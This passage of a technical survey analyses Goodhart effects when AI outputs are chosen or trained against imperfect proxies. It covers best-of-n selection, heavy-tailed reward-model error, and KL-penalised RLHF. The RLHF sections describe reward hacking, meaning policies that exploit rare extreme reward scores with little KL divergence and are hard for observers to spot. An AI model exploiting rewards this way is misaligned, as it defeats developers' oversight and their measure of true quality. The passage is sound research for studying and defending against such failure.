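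The rule fails badly when true value has no upper limit, because there are always better candidates to find. When there is a limit, candidates in the top fraction ε differ from each other by less than one or two typical errors, so selecting more finely gains little. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example with no upper limit, the tail of true value falls like 1/x⁶ and the tail of the error like 1/x^2.5. They give ε as 1/256, but they report that the harmful effect begins only when the selector keeps about one candidate in 2²², or four million.

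That example probably has a much larger error than they state, because their formula for scaling the error is upside down. Applying it as printed gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.145, which is consistent with a decline near one in 2²². The rule of thumb would then have stopped selection at the top 14%, about 600,000 times too early. If the ratio really were 1/256, the decline would begin only beyond one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

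When the error and the true value are both Gaussian, the paper's guideline is instead that the correlation remains useful as long as α exceeds roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). At an overall correlation of 0.99, this allows a selector to keep as few as one candidate in 50 billion. The same correlation gives a limit of 14% under the other set of assumptions, so setting a safe cut-off also requires information about the tails.

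### The doubtful second rise

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found numerically that, with log-normal error, true value rises, falls, and rises again at ε = 1/4 and, more strongly, at ε = 1/2. At ε = 1/16, true value only rose more slowly for a while. They got similar curves when they replaced the continuous range of true values with 10,000 equally spaced ones, but they have no proof of this pattern.

The second rise is probably a numerical artefact. The paper's code computes the chance of a large error by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which in standard double precision gives meaningless results for probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁶. Theory also predicts no second rise when the error is log-normal and answers are simply right or wrong. The rate ψ at which the log-density of the error falls increases up to a certain error size and then decreases, so expected true value rises to a single peak and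 then falls. For evenly spread true values at ε = 1/4, a direct evaluation also gives one peak, followed by a very slow decline.

With other error distributions, the share of right answers can rise a second time. With the previous section's mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, the share peaks at 87% when the selector keeps the top 4%, drops to 60% at the top 0.4%, and recovers only when selection is far stricter than any selector can achieve.

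### Best-of-n and the calibration curve

In best-of-n selection, the developer sets the number of draws n, and the winner's score varies from prompt to prompt. The calculation starts from the calibration curve Q(u), the expected true value of a candidate at position u (from 0 to 1) in the score distribution.

The winner's position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n candidates could win and one at position u beats all n − 1 rivals with probability uⁿ⁻¹. The winner's expected true value is therefore

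Vₙ = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui and colleagues credit this approach to a 2025 paper by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues. Threshold selection averages the same curve but gives equal weight to every position in the top fraction α and none to the rest.

A developer who has K scored answers to a prompt, and knows which are correct, can use the formula to estimate Vₙ for every n up to K without generating more answers. If the developer draws n of the K answers at random, the answer with rank j (counting from the lowest score) has the highest score of those drawn with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

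In the example where the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, Q peaks at about the 90th percentile. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n works best at n = 11. The winner is then right about 72% of the time, compared with about 66% at n = 100 and 58% at n = 1,000.

### Why best-of-n cannot add turns

One more draw changes the result only if the new answer beats the current winner. It then moves the winner up the calibration curve, and the gain or loss is the change in Q between the two positions. The move passes any given position u if all n earlier answers are below u and the new one is above it, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

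Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of going from 10 draws to 11 therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 91st percentile, while the effect of going from 100 to 101 depends mostly on the slope around the 99th.

Suppose Q rises up to some position u* and falls after it. Each extra draw multiplies the weight at each position u by u, so weights below u* shrink by a larger factor than weights above it. The part where Q falls therefore gains relative weight with every draw, and once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help either.

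Gui and colleagues extend this to calibration curves with several turns. They use an argument based on Descartes' rule of signs to prove that the best-of-n curve never has more turns than Q. Averaging over positions can smooth out a turn in Q but cannot create one, so a real decline in Vₙ means that Q falls somewhere. The same is true of threshold selection.

If Q has a single peak, a developer can stop increasing n once the next draw no longer helps, because no larger n will do better. But Q is usually an average over many prompts. If easy prompts peak early and hard ones late, the average can have two peaks even though each prompt has only one. The first fall in Vₙ may then come before a second, higher peak, so the developer should look at the two groups separately.

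### Where the peak falls in simulations

The simulations by Gui and colleagues mentioned in the previous section covered 162 combinations of three distributions of true value, nine kinds of error and six overall correlations, with 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination. Eight kinds of error were independent of true value, and the ninth, included as a stress test, grew with the size of the true value. Gui and colleagues counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the loss between the peak and n = 512 lay entirely above zero, after adjusting for having chosen the peak from the same data.

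When true values were evenly spread, 24 of the 54 combinations showed a decline, all with Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom. Another 20 kept rising up to 512 draws, and ten levelled off or gave an unclear result. With true values of 0 or 1, 28 of 54 combinations showed a decline. Only 17 did with Gaussian true values, which have no upper limit, because a candidate with a very high true value can then outscore one with a very large error.

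With 2.5 degrees of freedom and evenly spread true values, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss at n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the loss was 0.02 standard deviations, which few practical tests would detect.

True value did not decline when the error followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, although this distribution is heavy-tailed and true value must eventually return to baseline. With ν degrees of freedom, the density is log-concave only for errors of up to √ν times the error's scale. Expected true value therefore starts to fall only at scores that require an error of about that size, and n must be large enough for such errors to be common among winners. Gui and colleagues estimate the best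 n as one divided by the probability of an error larger than √ν times the scale. The last two rows of the table apply their formula to larger ν.

| Degrees of freedom | Chance of an error above √ν units | Estimated best n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 in 26 | 26 |
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 1 in 330,000 | 330,000 |

For right-or-wrong answers, exact calculations put the peak at 5, 11 and 22 to 24 draws for the first three rows, so the estimate is good when errors are large compared with the range of true values. With smaller errors, the peak comes after more draws. With 30 degrees of freedom, a decline would need about 640 times as many draws as the simulation used.

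The return to baseline is also slower when ν, the number of degrees of freedom, is large. For large n, the advantage over random choice shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30. A developer could not distinguish the error with ν = 30 from a Gaussian one using the simulated curves alone, even though the two have opposite limits.

### Defects that testing cannot reach

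Gui and colleagues also derive a limit on what any best-of-n test can reveal. Take two reward models whose calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores. They can give different results only if at least one of the n draws lands in that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If true values lie between r_min and r_max, the difference between the two expected results is therefore at most

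(r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · nδ

Suppose a reward model works well except in the top 1 in 100,000 of its scores, where every answer is wrong. At n = 512, this defect lowers the share of right answers by at most about half a percentage point, which sampling noise could easily hide. At n = 100,000, at least one draw lands in the faulty region 63% of the time, and the selected answer is then wrong. In general, a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and once n is several times larger, the selected answer almost always comes from the faulty region.

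Testing up to a given number of draws therefore cannot certify that a larger number is safe. For any measured curve, however smoothly it rises, there is another calibration curve that gives almost the same results over the tested range and then falls back to baseline. Gui and colleagues construct an example by adding a small share of heavy-tailed errors to Gaussian ones. As the number of draws grows, the heavy-tailed errors come to account for nearly all of the highest scores, however small their share. Halving that share doubles the number of draws over which the bound guarantees that they stay hidden.

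For threshold selection, a similar argument limits the effect to at most δ/α times the range of true values. Testing the top 1% of candidates therefore gives almost no information about the top one in a million.

Looking at the error tail directly only partly avoids the problem. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of low-value answers that exceed each score, because the slope at high scores indicates which of the three limits applies. The plot can reveal a heavy tail earlier than a best-of-n curve if the tail already has its final shape within the sample. But if one answer in a million has a heavy-tailed error, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none, and the plot will look Gaussian.

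## When error depends on true value, selection can do worse than random choice

When a proxy's error is independent of true value, selecting on the proxy does no worse on average than choosing at random. This is no longer guaranteed when good and poor candidates have different error distributions, even if the errors are light-tailed. For example, a test's errors can be Gaussian and average zero at every level of ability, yet the employees who pass a strict enough cut-off can still be mostly below average.

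### Jointly Gaussian value and error

The simplest form of dependence is a correlation. Suppose V and X are jointly Gaussian with means of 0, variances a and b, and covariance c. The expected true value at a score of u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The fraction is the covariance between true value and score divided by the variance of the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same coefficient for threshold selection, where the average true value above a high cut-off m is about m times this fraction. Since the relation is a straight line, its slope has the same sign at every score. Stricter selection therefore always raises the average true value if c is above −a, and always lowers it if c is below −a, even at the mildest cut-off.

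Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which rules out the harmful case. A covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in size, so c can fall below −a only if the error varies more than true value does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less true value. The correlation between score and true value across all candidates is −0.35. An employer could discover this by hiring a few dozen people at random and comparing their test scores with their later performance, but would find it much harder to detect a proxy that fails only among the top scorers.

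When a is larger than b, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a negative covariance raises the expected true value of candidates who score above a given cut-off. But the covariance also changes how many candidates pass. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, moving c from 0.3 to −0.3 raises the slope from 0.62 to 0.78 and lowers the overall correlation from 0.90 to 0.74. The negative covariance therefore makes this test worse for an employer who hires a fixed number of candidates. The top 1% have an average true value of 2.4 standard deviations when c = 0.3, but 2.0 when c = −0.3.

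### Why spread outweighs the average at extreme scores

The spread of the error can also depend on true value. In the maths example, suppose there are equal numbers of right answers (V = 1) and wrong ones (V = 0), and the error is Gaussian with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones.

At a cut-off of 2, a right answer passes if its error is at least 1, and a wrong answer passes if its error is at least 2. Each is one standard deviation for its group, so 16% of both groups pass and selection does no better than chance. At a cut-off of 3, the error must be at least two standard deviations for a right answer but only 1.5 for a wrong one, and 25% of the answers that pass are right. At a cut-off of 4, only 6% are right. The best cut-off is a little below 0.5, where the selector keeps more than half of all answers and 63% of those are right.

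Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call "scale beats shift". If the error at true value v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ(v), the log-probability density of a score u is, up to a constant,

−u²/(2σ²(v)) + u·v/σ²(v) − v²/(2σ²(v)) − ln σ(v)

For large u, the first term dominates because it grows with u², while the second grows with u. The first term depends on v only through the spread, whereas the second also depends on v directly. Nearly all candidates with extreme scores are therefore those with the widest errors. If true value is bounded, σ(v) is continuous and a single true value has the widest errors, the expected true value at very high scores approaches that value. This limit is below baseline whenever the noisiest candidates are worse than average. If all candidates have the same spread, the first term is the same for everyone, and the second favours the highest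 true value, as with independent Gaussian error.

In one special case, errors are proportional to true value, so U = V(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian. The spread of the errors then grows with the absolute value of V. If true values range from −2 to 1, hard selection would therefore converge on candidates with a true value of −2, the worst available.

Gui and colleagues simulated twelve combinations of this kind, with true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, a standard deviation of 1 and a baseline of 0. The spread of the error differed by a factor of about 7.4 between the two ends of the range. In the six combinations where better candidates had wider errors, best-of-n selection performed best at 512 draws, the largest number tested. In the six where worse candidates had wider errors, performance clearly declined after its peak in four. The largest drop from the peak to 512 draws was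 1.94. Since the peak average cannot have exceeded 1.73, that combination must have ended below baseline. The proxy's overall ranking accuracy was a poor guide to these declines, as it was still 0.83 in one of the combinations that declined.

### A noisy band of below-average candidates

Selection can do worse than random choice even when the noisiest candidates are not the worst ones and only a minority have any error. Suppose true value is standard normal and every score is exact, except for the roughly 14% of candidates with a true value between −2 and −1, whose scores have a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4.

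To pass a cut-off of 4, a candidate outside the band must have a true value at least four standard deviations above average, as one person in 32,000 does. A candidate with a true value of −1 needs an error of at least 5 to pass. Since the error has a standard deviation of 2, one in 161 such candidates will pass.

| Cut-off | Share kept | Selected from the noisy band | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
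| 1 | 17% | 9% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 22% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 60% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | 94% | −0.97 |
| 5 | 0.011% | 99.7% | −1.26 |

An employer who uses this test to hire the top 3% does very well, but one who hires only the top one in 2,000 does much worse than by hiring at random. Once almost everyone selected comes from the band, stricter selection favours those in it who need the smallest error to pass, so the average true value of those selected rises slowly from −1.26 towards −1, the band's upper edge.

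Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote, with the noisy band between −1 and 1. They use it to show that true value need not grow without limit when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. They state that true value tends to 0, but direct calculation gives 1. For candidates in the band, the probability density of true value v at a high score u is proportional to

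exp(−v²/2 − (u − v)²/8)

which, as a function of v, is proportional to exp(u·v/4 − 5v²/8). The term u·v/4 grows with the score, so the weight moves to the top edge of the band. The limit would be 0 only if a high score gave no information about where in the band a candidate was.

The average true value of the selected candidates converges slowly to 1. It dips to about 0.32 near a cut-off of 4, and is only 0.57 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.96 at 100. The footnote's conclusion still holds after the correction, because true value stops growing. But the limit is one standard deviation above the baseline, so true value does not return to the baseline in this example, or fall below it. It does fall below the baseline when the band is moved below the average, as in the table.

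### A contest between right and wrong answers

Many tasks for language models have answers that are either right or wrong. On these tasks, best-of-n picks a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this case by directly comparing the score distributions of right and wrong answers, without assuming anything about how the error relates to true value.

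The effect of the second draw depends on ordinary comparisons. Let p be the share of answers that are right and q the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two draws, the winner is right if both answers are right, or if only one is and it has the higher score. Going from one draw to two therefore changes the share of right answers by

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

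which is positive exactly when q is above one half. For very large n, only the upper tails matter. Combining the two conditions gives four phases:

| | Right answers dominate the upper tail | Wrong answers dominate the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers win most pairs | Steady improvement | Improvement, then decline to 0 |
| Wrong answers win most pairs | Decline, then improvement to 1 | Steady decline |

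These patterns are typical rather than guaranteed, since the two conditions determine only the beginning and end of the curve. Yano and colleagues call the phase of improvement followed by decline "reward hacking". A reward model in this phase would pass a test on pairs of answers, because it usually scores the right answer higher, but with heavy sampling it would select a wrong answer almost every time. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the phase occurs when right answers have the higher mean (μc > μw) and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σw > σc).

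Yano and colleagues also estimate when the tail takes over. The highest of n Gaussian scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two highest scores equal,

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

and solving for n gives a turnover scale of

exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²))

With a gap of 1 between the means, the scale is about 3,000 draws if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. Because the difference between the standard deviations is squared inside an exponential, a small error in estimating them can change the scale by orders of magnitude.

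Yano and colleagues describe the scale as an approximate crossing point, not the best number of draws, and the two can be far apart. The table gives direct calculations for the case where right and wrong answers are equally common and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1.

| Difference in standard deviation | Turnover scale | Best n | Back to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,000 | about 30 | about 40,000 |
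| 0.5 | 7 | about 5 | about 60 |

In the first row, 74% of winners are right at 30 draws and 63% at 3,000. A developer who sampled up to the turnover scale would therefore generate 100 times as many answers and lose 11 percentage points of accuracy, though the result would still be better than a random choice. The formula also leaves out p. If only one answer in 100 is right, the wrong answers have 99 times as many chances to produce an extreme score.

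### Heavy tails that vary with true value

According to Gui and colleagues, when answers are either right or wrong, the group with the heavier tail dominates the extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread dominates. A higher true value matters only if the spreads are also equal. Two constructions show how badly selection can perform when the tail varies with true value.

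In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is 1 and the minimum is 0. A candidate with true value v has an error above x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x ≥ η

where η is the smallest possible error. The smaller v is, the more slowly this probability falls. Averaged over all candidates, the error has a power-law tail, P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), and a larger b means a lighter tail. For a very high cut-off m, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average true value of the selected candidates is about (η/m)^(b−1). It goes to 0, the worst possible value, and at a given cut-off it is lower when the error has the lighter tail. With η = 1 and a cut-off of 100, the average is one in 10,000 for b = 3 and one in 100 million for b = 5.

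The surprising effect of lighter tails comes from measuring selection by the cut-off. The expression (η/m)^(b−1) is also close to the share of candidates who pass. If a selector keeps the top one in 100 million candidates, the average true value of those kept is about one 100-millionth, whether b is 3 or 5. Selection fails here because the worst candidates have the largest errors. Changing b stretches or compresses those errors without changing which candidates have them, so it has little effect on who ranks highest.

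El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in their Theorem 6 that the loss can even be unlimited. In their example, the best candidates have a true value of 0, and the shortfall −V is exponential with mean 1. The baseline is therefore −1, and there is no lower limit. At every true value, the error has mean 0 and the same variance, so neither bias nor spread distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. Only the shape of the tail differs. The density of large errors falls like x^(−β), with

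β = 4 + 1/(1 − v)

which is 5 for the best candidates and gets closer to 4 as v decreases. Worse candidates thus have slightly heavier tails, and as the cut-off rises, the average true value of those selected goes to minus infinity.

It gets there extremely slowly. The number of selected candidates with true value v is roughly proportional to e^v · t^(−3 − 1/(1 − v)), where t is the cut-off measured in units of the error's scale. This number is largest near v = 1 − √(ln t). At a cut-off of one million units, the most common true value among selected candidates is about −2.7, and only around one candidate in 10²⁰ passes. Lowering the most common value to −10 would take a cut-off above 10⁵² units. The theorem rules out any general limit on the damage, but in this example no selector could get far below baseline. The Gaussian example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 falls below baseline once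 the selector keeps less than the top 16%.

### Why error would depend on true value

One reason to expect error to depend on true value is that measured and unmeasured goods often compete for the same resources. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a model of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In the model, a state of the world has several good features, and a limited budget constrains how much of each it can have. True utility depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the model, restates the main result, that when the proxy is maximised, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

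Neth illustrates this with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither good can be negative, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best achievable state has x = y = 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Suppose only happiness can be measured, so the proxy is x. The error (proxy minus true value) is then −y, which is largest where there is least beauty. Maximising x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25.

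An optimiser that starts at x = y = 3 has unspent budget, so it can raise x to 3.58 without lowering y, which increases utility from 6 to 6.58. After that, raising x further lowers y by 2^(x−y) units per unit of x, a rate that grows as x rises. At x = 4, y has fallen to 2 and utility is back to 6. Raising happiness (x) by the last quarter of a point then lowers beauty (y) by two points. If the optimiser stopped slightly short of the maximum, it would avoid much of this loss.

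This changing rate of exchange explains why the model has a turning point and the jointly Gaussian case does not. If x and y are jointly Gaussian, selecting on x changes x + y by an average of 1 + Cov(x, y)/Var(x) for each extra unit of x. Selection therefore harms exactly when each extra unit of x comes with an average loss of more than one unit of y, and this average is the same at every score. With a curved budget limit, the trade can start out favourable and become harmful. A proxy can also look good among ordinary candidates, because people or organisations with more resources tend to have more of both goods, while the few at the top got there by sacrificing the unmeasured good. In Neth's example, a department counts publications. Research improves at first, but then the department starts to flood journals with variations of the same paper.

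Driving the unmeasured features to their minimum is not necessarily harmful overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which optimisation can push true utility below any chosen level if some unmeasured feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. Starting from x = y = 2, with a utility of 4, maximising happiness raises utility to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0. He also notes that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For example, applying an S-shaped function to x + y keeps utility between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Compactness then fails, although proxy optimisation does the same kind of damage.

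Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every affordable state with the highest true utility, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot give the best result.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unmeasured feature is above its minimum at the start, and every affordable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

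The example with two goods satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance from x = y = 3 but not from x = y = 2. Neth measures a separate loss for each condition. Maximising happiness yields 2.39 points less utility than the best attainable state, so it would be worth giving up to 2.39 points to find out what really matters and pursue it. It yields 1.75 points less than the starting state x = y = 3.

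Actual Balance is the closest counterpart to a fall below baseline, but it uses a different baseline. Neth compares the outcome with the present state of the world, which people may have spent years improving, while the selection theorems compare it with a random candidate. A company that maximises a proxy could do worse than under its current policy but still better than under a policy drawn at random. The results also describe only the end of the process. Neth acknowledges that determining how soon true utility starts to fall would require further assumptions about the optimiser's path.

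Actual Balance is plausible where an unmeasured feature is essential and easy to sacrifice, such as safety in a factory judged by its output. It is less plausible where neglect can do little harm or where the starting point is poor. For example, a school that teaches to the test may still be better than one that teaches almost nothing.

Error may depend on true value for reasons other than competition for resources. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why true quality has declined when researchers optimised against reward models, even though the reward models Kwa's team examined appeared to be light-tailed. They suggest that pushing for high error may produce answers with features that people dislike, and say more research is needed to find out why. A reward model's errors may also vary more on kinds of answers that were rare in its training data. Hard selection will then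 favour those answers, which hurts if they are mostly bad and helps if they are mostly unusually good, as in the six simulations where better candidates had the wider errors.

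## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty under heavy-tailed reward error

Threshold selection and best-of-n pick from the answers a model already gives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself, by training it to maximise the average score from a reward model minus a KL penalty:

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL penalty in effect subtracts β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward for each answer y. With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made 1,000 times as probable loses 0.69 points of reward.

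*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate during training, though it also limits how much the policy can learn. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail to keep the reward accurate when the reward error has a heavy tail.

### A large reward for very little divergence

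Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any reward target and any positive KL limit, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the original is within the limit.

To construct one, choose a threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and lower the probability of all other scores in proportion. Scores above t average more than t, so the mean rises by at least about (c/t) · t = c. Relative probabilities do not change within either group, so the divergence has only two terms:

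(c/t) · ln((c/t)/P(X > t)) + (1 − c/t) · ln((1 − c/t)/P(X ≤ t))

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is less than c · ln(1/P(X > t))/t. A heavy tail means that ln(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the first term vanishes too.

Take the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, with c = 10 and t = 10,000. Under the reference policy, one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. The new policy gives such answers one time in 1,000. They average 15,000 points, so the mean reward rises by about 15. The first term of the divergence is 0.001 · ln(10⁹), or 0.021, and the second is −0.001, for a total of about 0.02 nats. Higher thresholds make the same gain cheaper:

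| Threshold | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Gain in reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 20 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain can also grow while the divergence shrinks. If the new policy exceeds t with probability 1/t^0.8 instead of 10/t, then at t = 10 billion the gain is 150 units and the divergence is half a millionth of a nat.

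The same construction requires a large KL divergence when the error has lighter tails. At t = 10,000 and c = 10, it would gain about 10 units with a KL divergence of about 10 nats if the error were exponential with mean 1. If the error were standard Gaussian, the KL divergence would be about 50,000 nats.

The penalty fails because it depends on how often the policy gives unusual answers, and not on how high those answers score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic checkers, notes that a small KL divergence keeps the probability of exploiting the checker small if that probability was small under the reference policy. The policies in the table meet this condition and rarely exploit the reward model, but each exploit scores so highly that it dominates the average.

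### Extending the result to language models

Theorem 1 changes a distribution of scores, but training changes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). Theorem 3 connects the two. It multiplies the probability of each complete text the reference policy can write by one factor if the text's score is above t and another if it is below. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions is the same for texts as for scores. A language model can then reproduce the new distribution of texts by giving each token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

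The proof works because the model alone determines the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not cover a game with dice, where a policy can change its moves but cannot make lucky rolls more common.

The resulting policy would be hard to recognise from its answers. At t = 10,000, someone who read 300 of them would have a 74% chance of seeing nothing unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that preceded the paper, originally claimed that an observer might find it impossible to tell such a policy from the reference policy. A reader objected that training would have to produce some of the extreme answers, and that their scores would make them obvious outliers. The objection was accepted, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult". The remaining concern was about future training methods that people cannot inspect in this way, or that produce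 policies able to exploit a reward in situations absent from training.

### Why true value stays near the baseline

In the example with t = 10,000, the new policy differs from the reference policy in only about one answer in 1,000. If true value lies between 0 and 1, its average can therefore change by at most about 0.001, regardless of which answers the policy exploits.

Theorem 2 covers true values without such limits. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, a bounded KL divergence keeps its average bounded, and the average returns to its original level as the divergence goes to zero. A standard inequality gives the size of the possible gain. For any s > 0,

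E_π[V] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^(sV)])/s

If V is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s gives an upper bound of σ · √(2 · KL) on the gain. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the average true value can rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Corollary 1 combines the theorems. If true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to zero and their true value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. Neither the theorems nor the corollary requires the error to be independent of true value.

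The phrase "no higher" matters because the paper defines a light tail by the upper tail only. Suppose an error of size x always comes with damage of x/2, so that true value is −x/2 and the proxy score is x/2. The example's policy then gains 7.5 units of proxy reward and loses 7.5 units of true value, while its KL divergence is still 0.02 nats. The post describes an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, which might accept a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation. A KL penalty prevents such losses only if very bad outcomes are light-tailed too.

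True value could also have a heavy upper tail. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one person replying accepts that almost any combination of outcomes is then possible with almost no KL divergence, including unlimited true value.

### The policy that the penalty favours

When the objective has a maximum, one can write down the policy that achieves it:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β)/Z, where Z = E_π₀[e^(U/β)]

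Each answer's probability changes by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 0.5, one extra point of score makes an answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable relative to the others. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the result to information theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and states that these policies get the highest possible proxy reward for their KL divergence.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula for π* implies that U(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

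E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy.

Since U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference policy, the first factor changes only the distribution of V and the second changes only the distribution of X. The average true value becomes

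E[V · e^(V/β)]/E[e^(V/β)]

which does not involve the error at all. For a given β, training raises true value exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward. This is also the formula for the plateau that Gui and colleagues found under selection, with 1/β in place of λ*.

The error still adds to the divergence. Suppose V and X are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, true value rises by two standard deviations and the divergence is 4 nats, half of which comes from the shift in the error. With a perfect reward, the same rise would take only 2 nats, and 4 nats would give a rise of 2.8 standard deviations. So a developer who holds the divergence fixed, rather than β, does lose true value because of the error.

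If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, Z is infinite for every β, and no best policy exists. In the example with t = 10,000, even at β = 100 the KL penalty removes only 2 of the policy's 15 extra units of reward. Raising the threshold and c further would increase the penalised reward without limit.

### How light the error's tail must be

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which the optimal policy's true value goes to infinity as β goes to zero. This happens if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. When V and X are Gaussian, the result follows from the factorisation, because true value rises by σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of V.

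However, the theorem as stated is too broad. An exponential error with rate λ counts as light-tailed under the paper's definition, but the average of e^(X/β) is finite only when 1/β is below λ. Once 1/β reaches λ, Z is infinite and no optimal policy exists, so the optimal policy's true value has no limit as β goes to zero.

When V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the error is exponential with rate 1, the optimal policy's true value rises towards one standard deviation above the baseline as β falls towards 1. Threshold selection reaches the same plateau. There is no optimum at any β below 1, because the construction in Theorem 1 adds about c units of reward while increasing the KL divergence by about c nats. Its net gain is about (1 − β) · c, which grows without limit as c does. The theorem needs a stricter condition, such as E[e^(sX)] and E[e^(sV)] being finite for every s, which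 Gaussian distributions satisfy.

Independence matters at least as much. Without it, the distribution of true value under the optimal policy is proportional to

f_V(v) · e^(v/β) · E[e^(X/β) | V = v]

The last factor favours the candidates with the largest or most variable errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar extra factor for a reward that mixes real acceptability with a spurious component.

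In the previous section's maths example, the errors were Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers (V = 1) and 2 for wrong answers (V = 0). The log-odds of a right answer under the optimal policy are then 1/β − 1.5/β².

| β | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2% |

With any β below 1.5, the trained model does worse than the reference policy, even though the errors are Gaussian and the optimum always exists.

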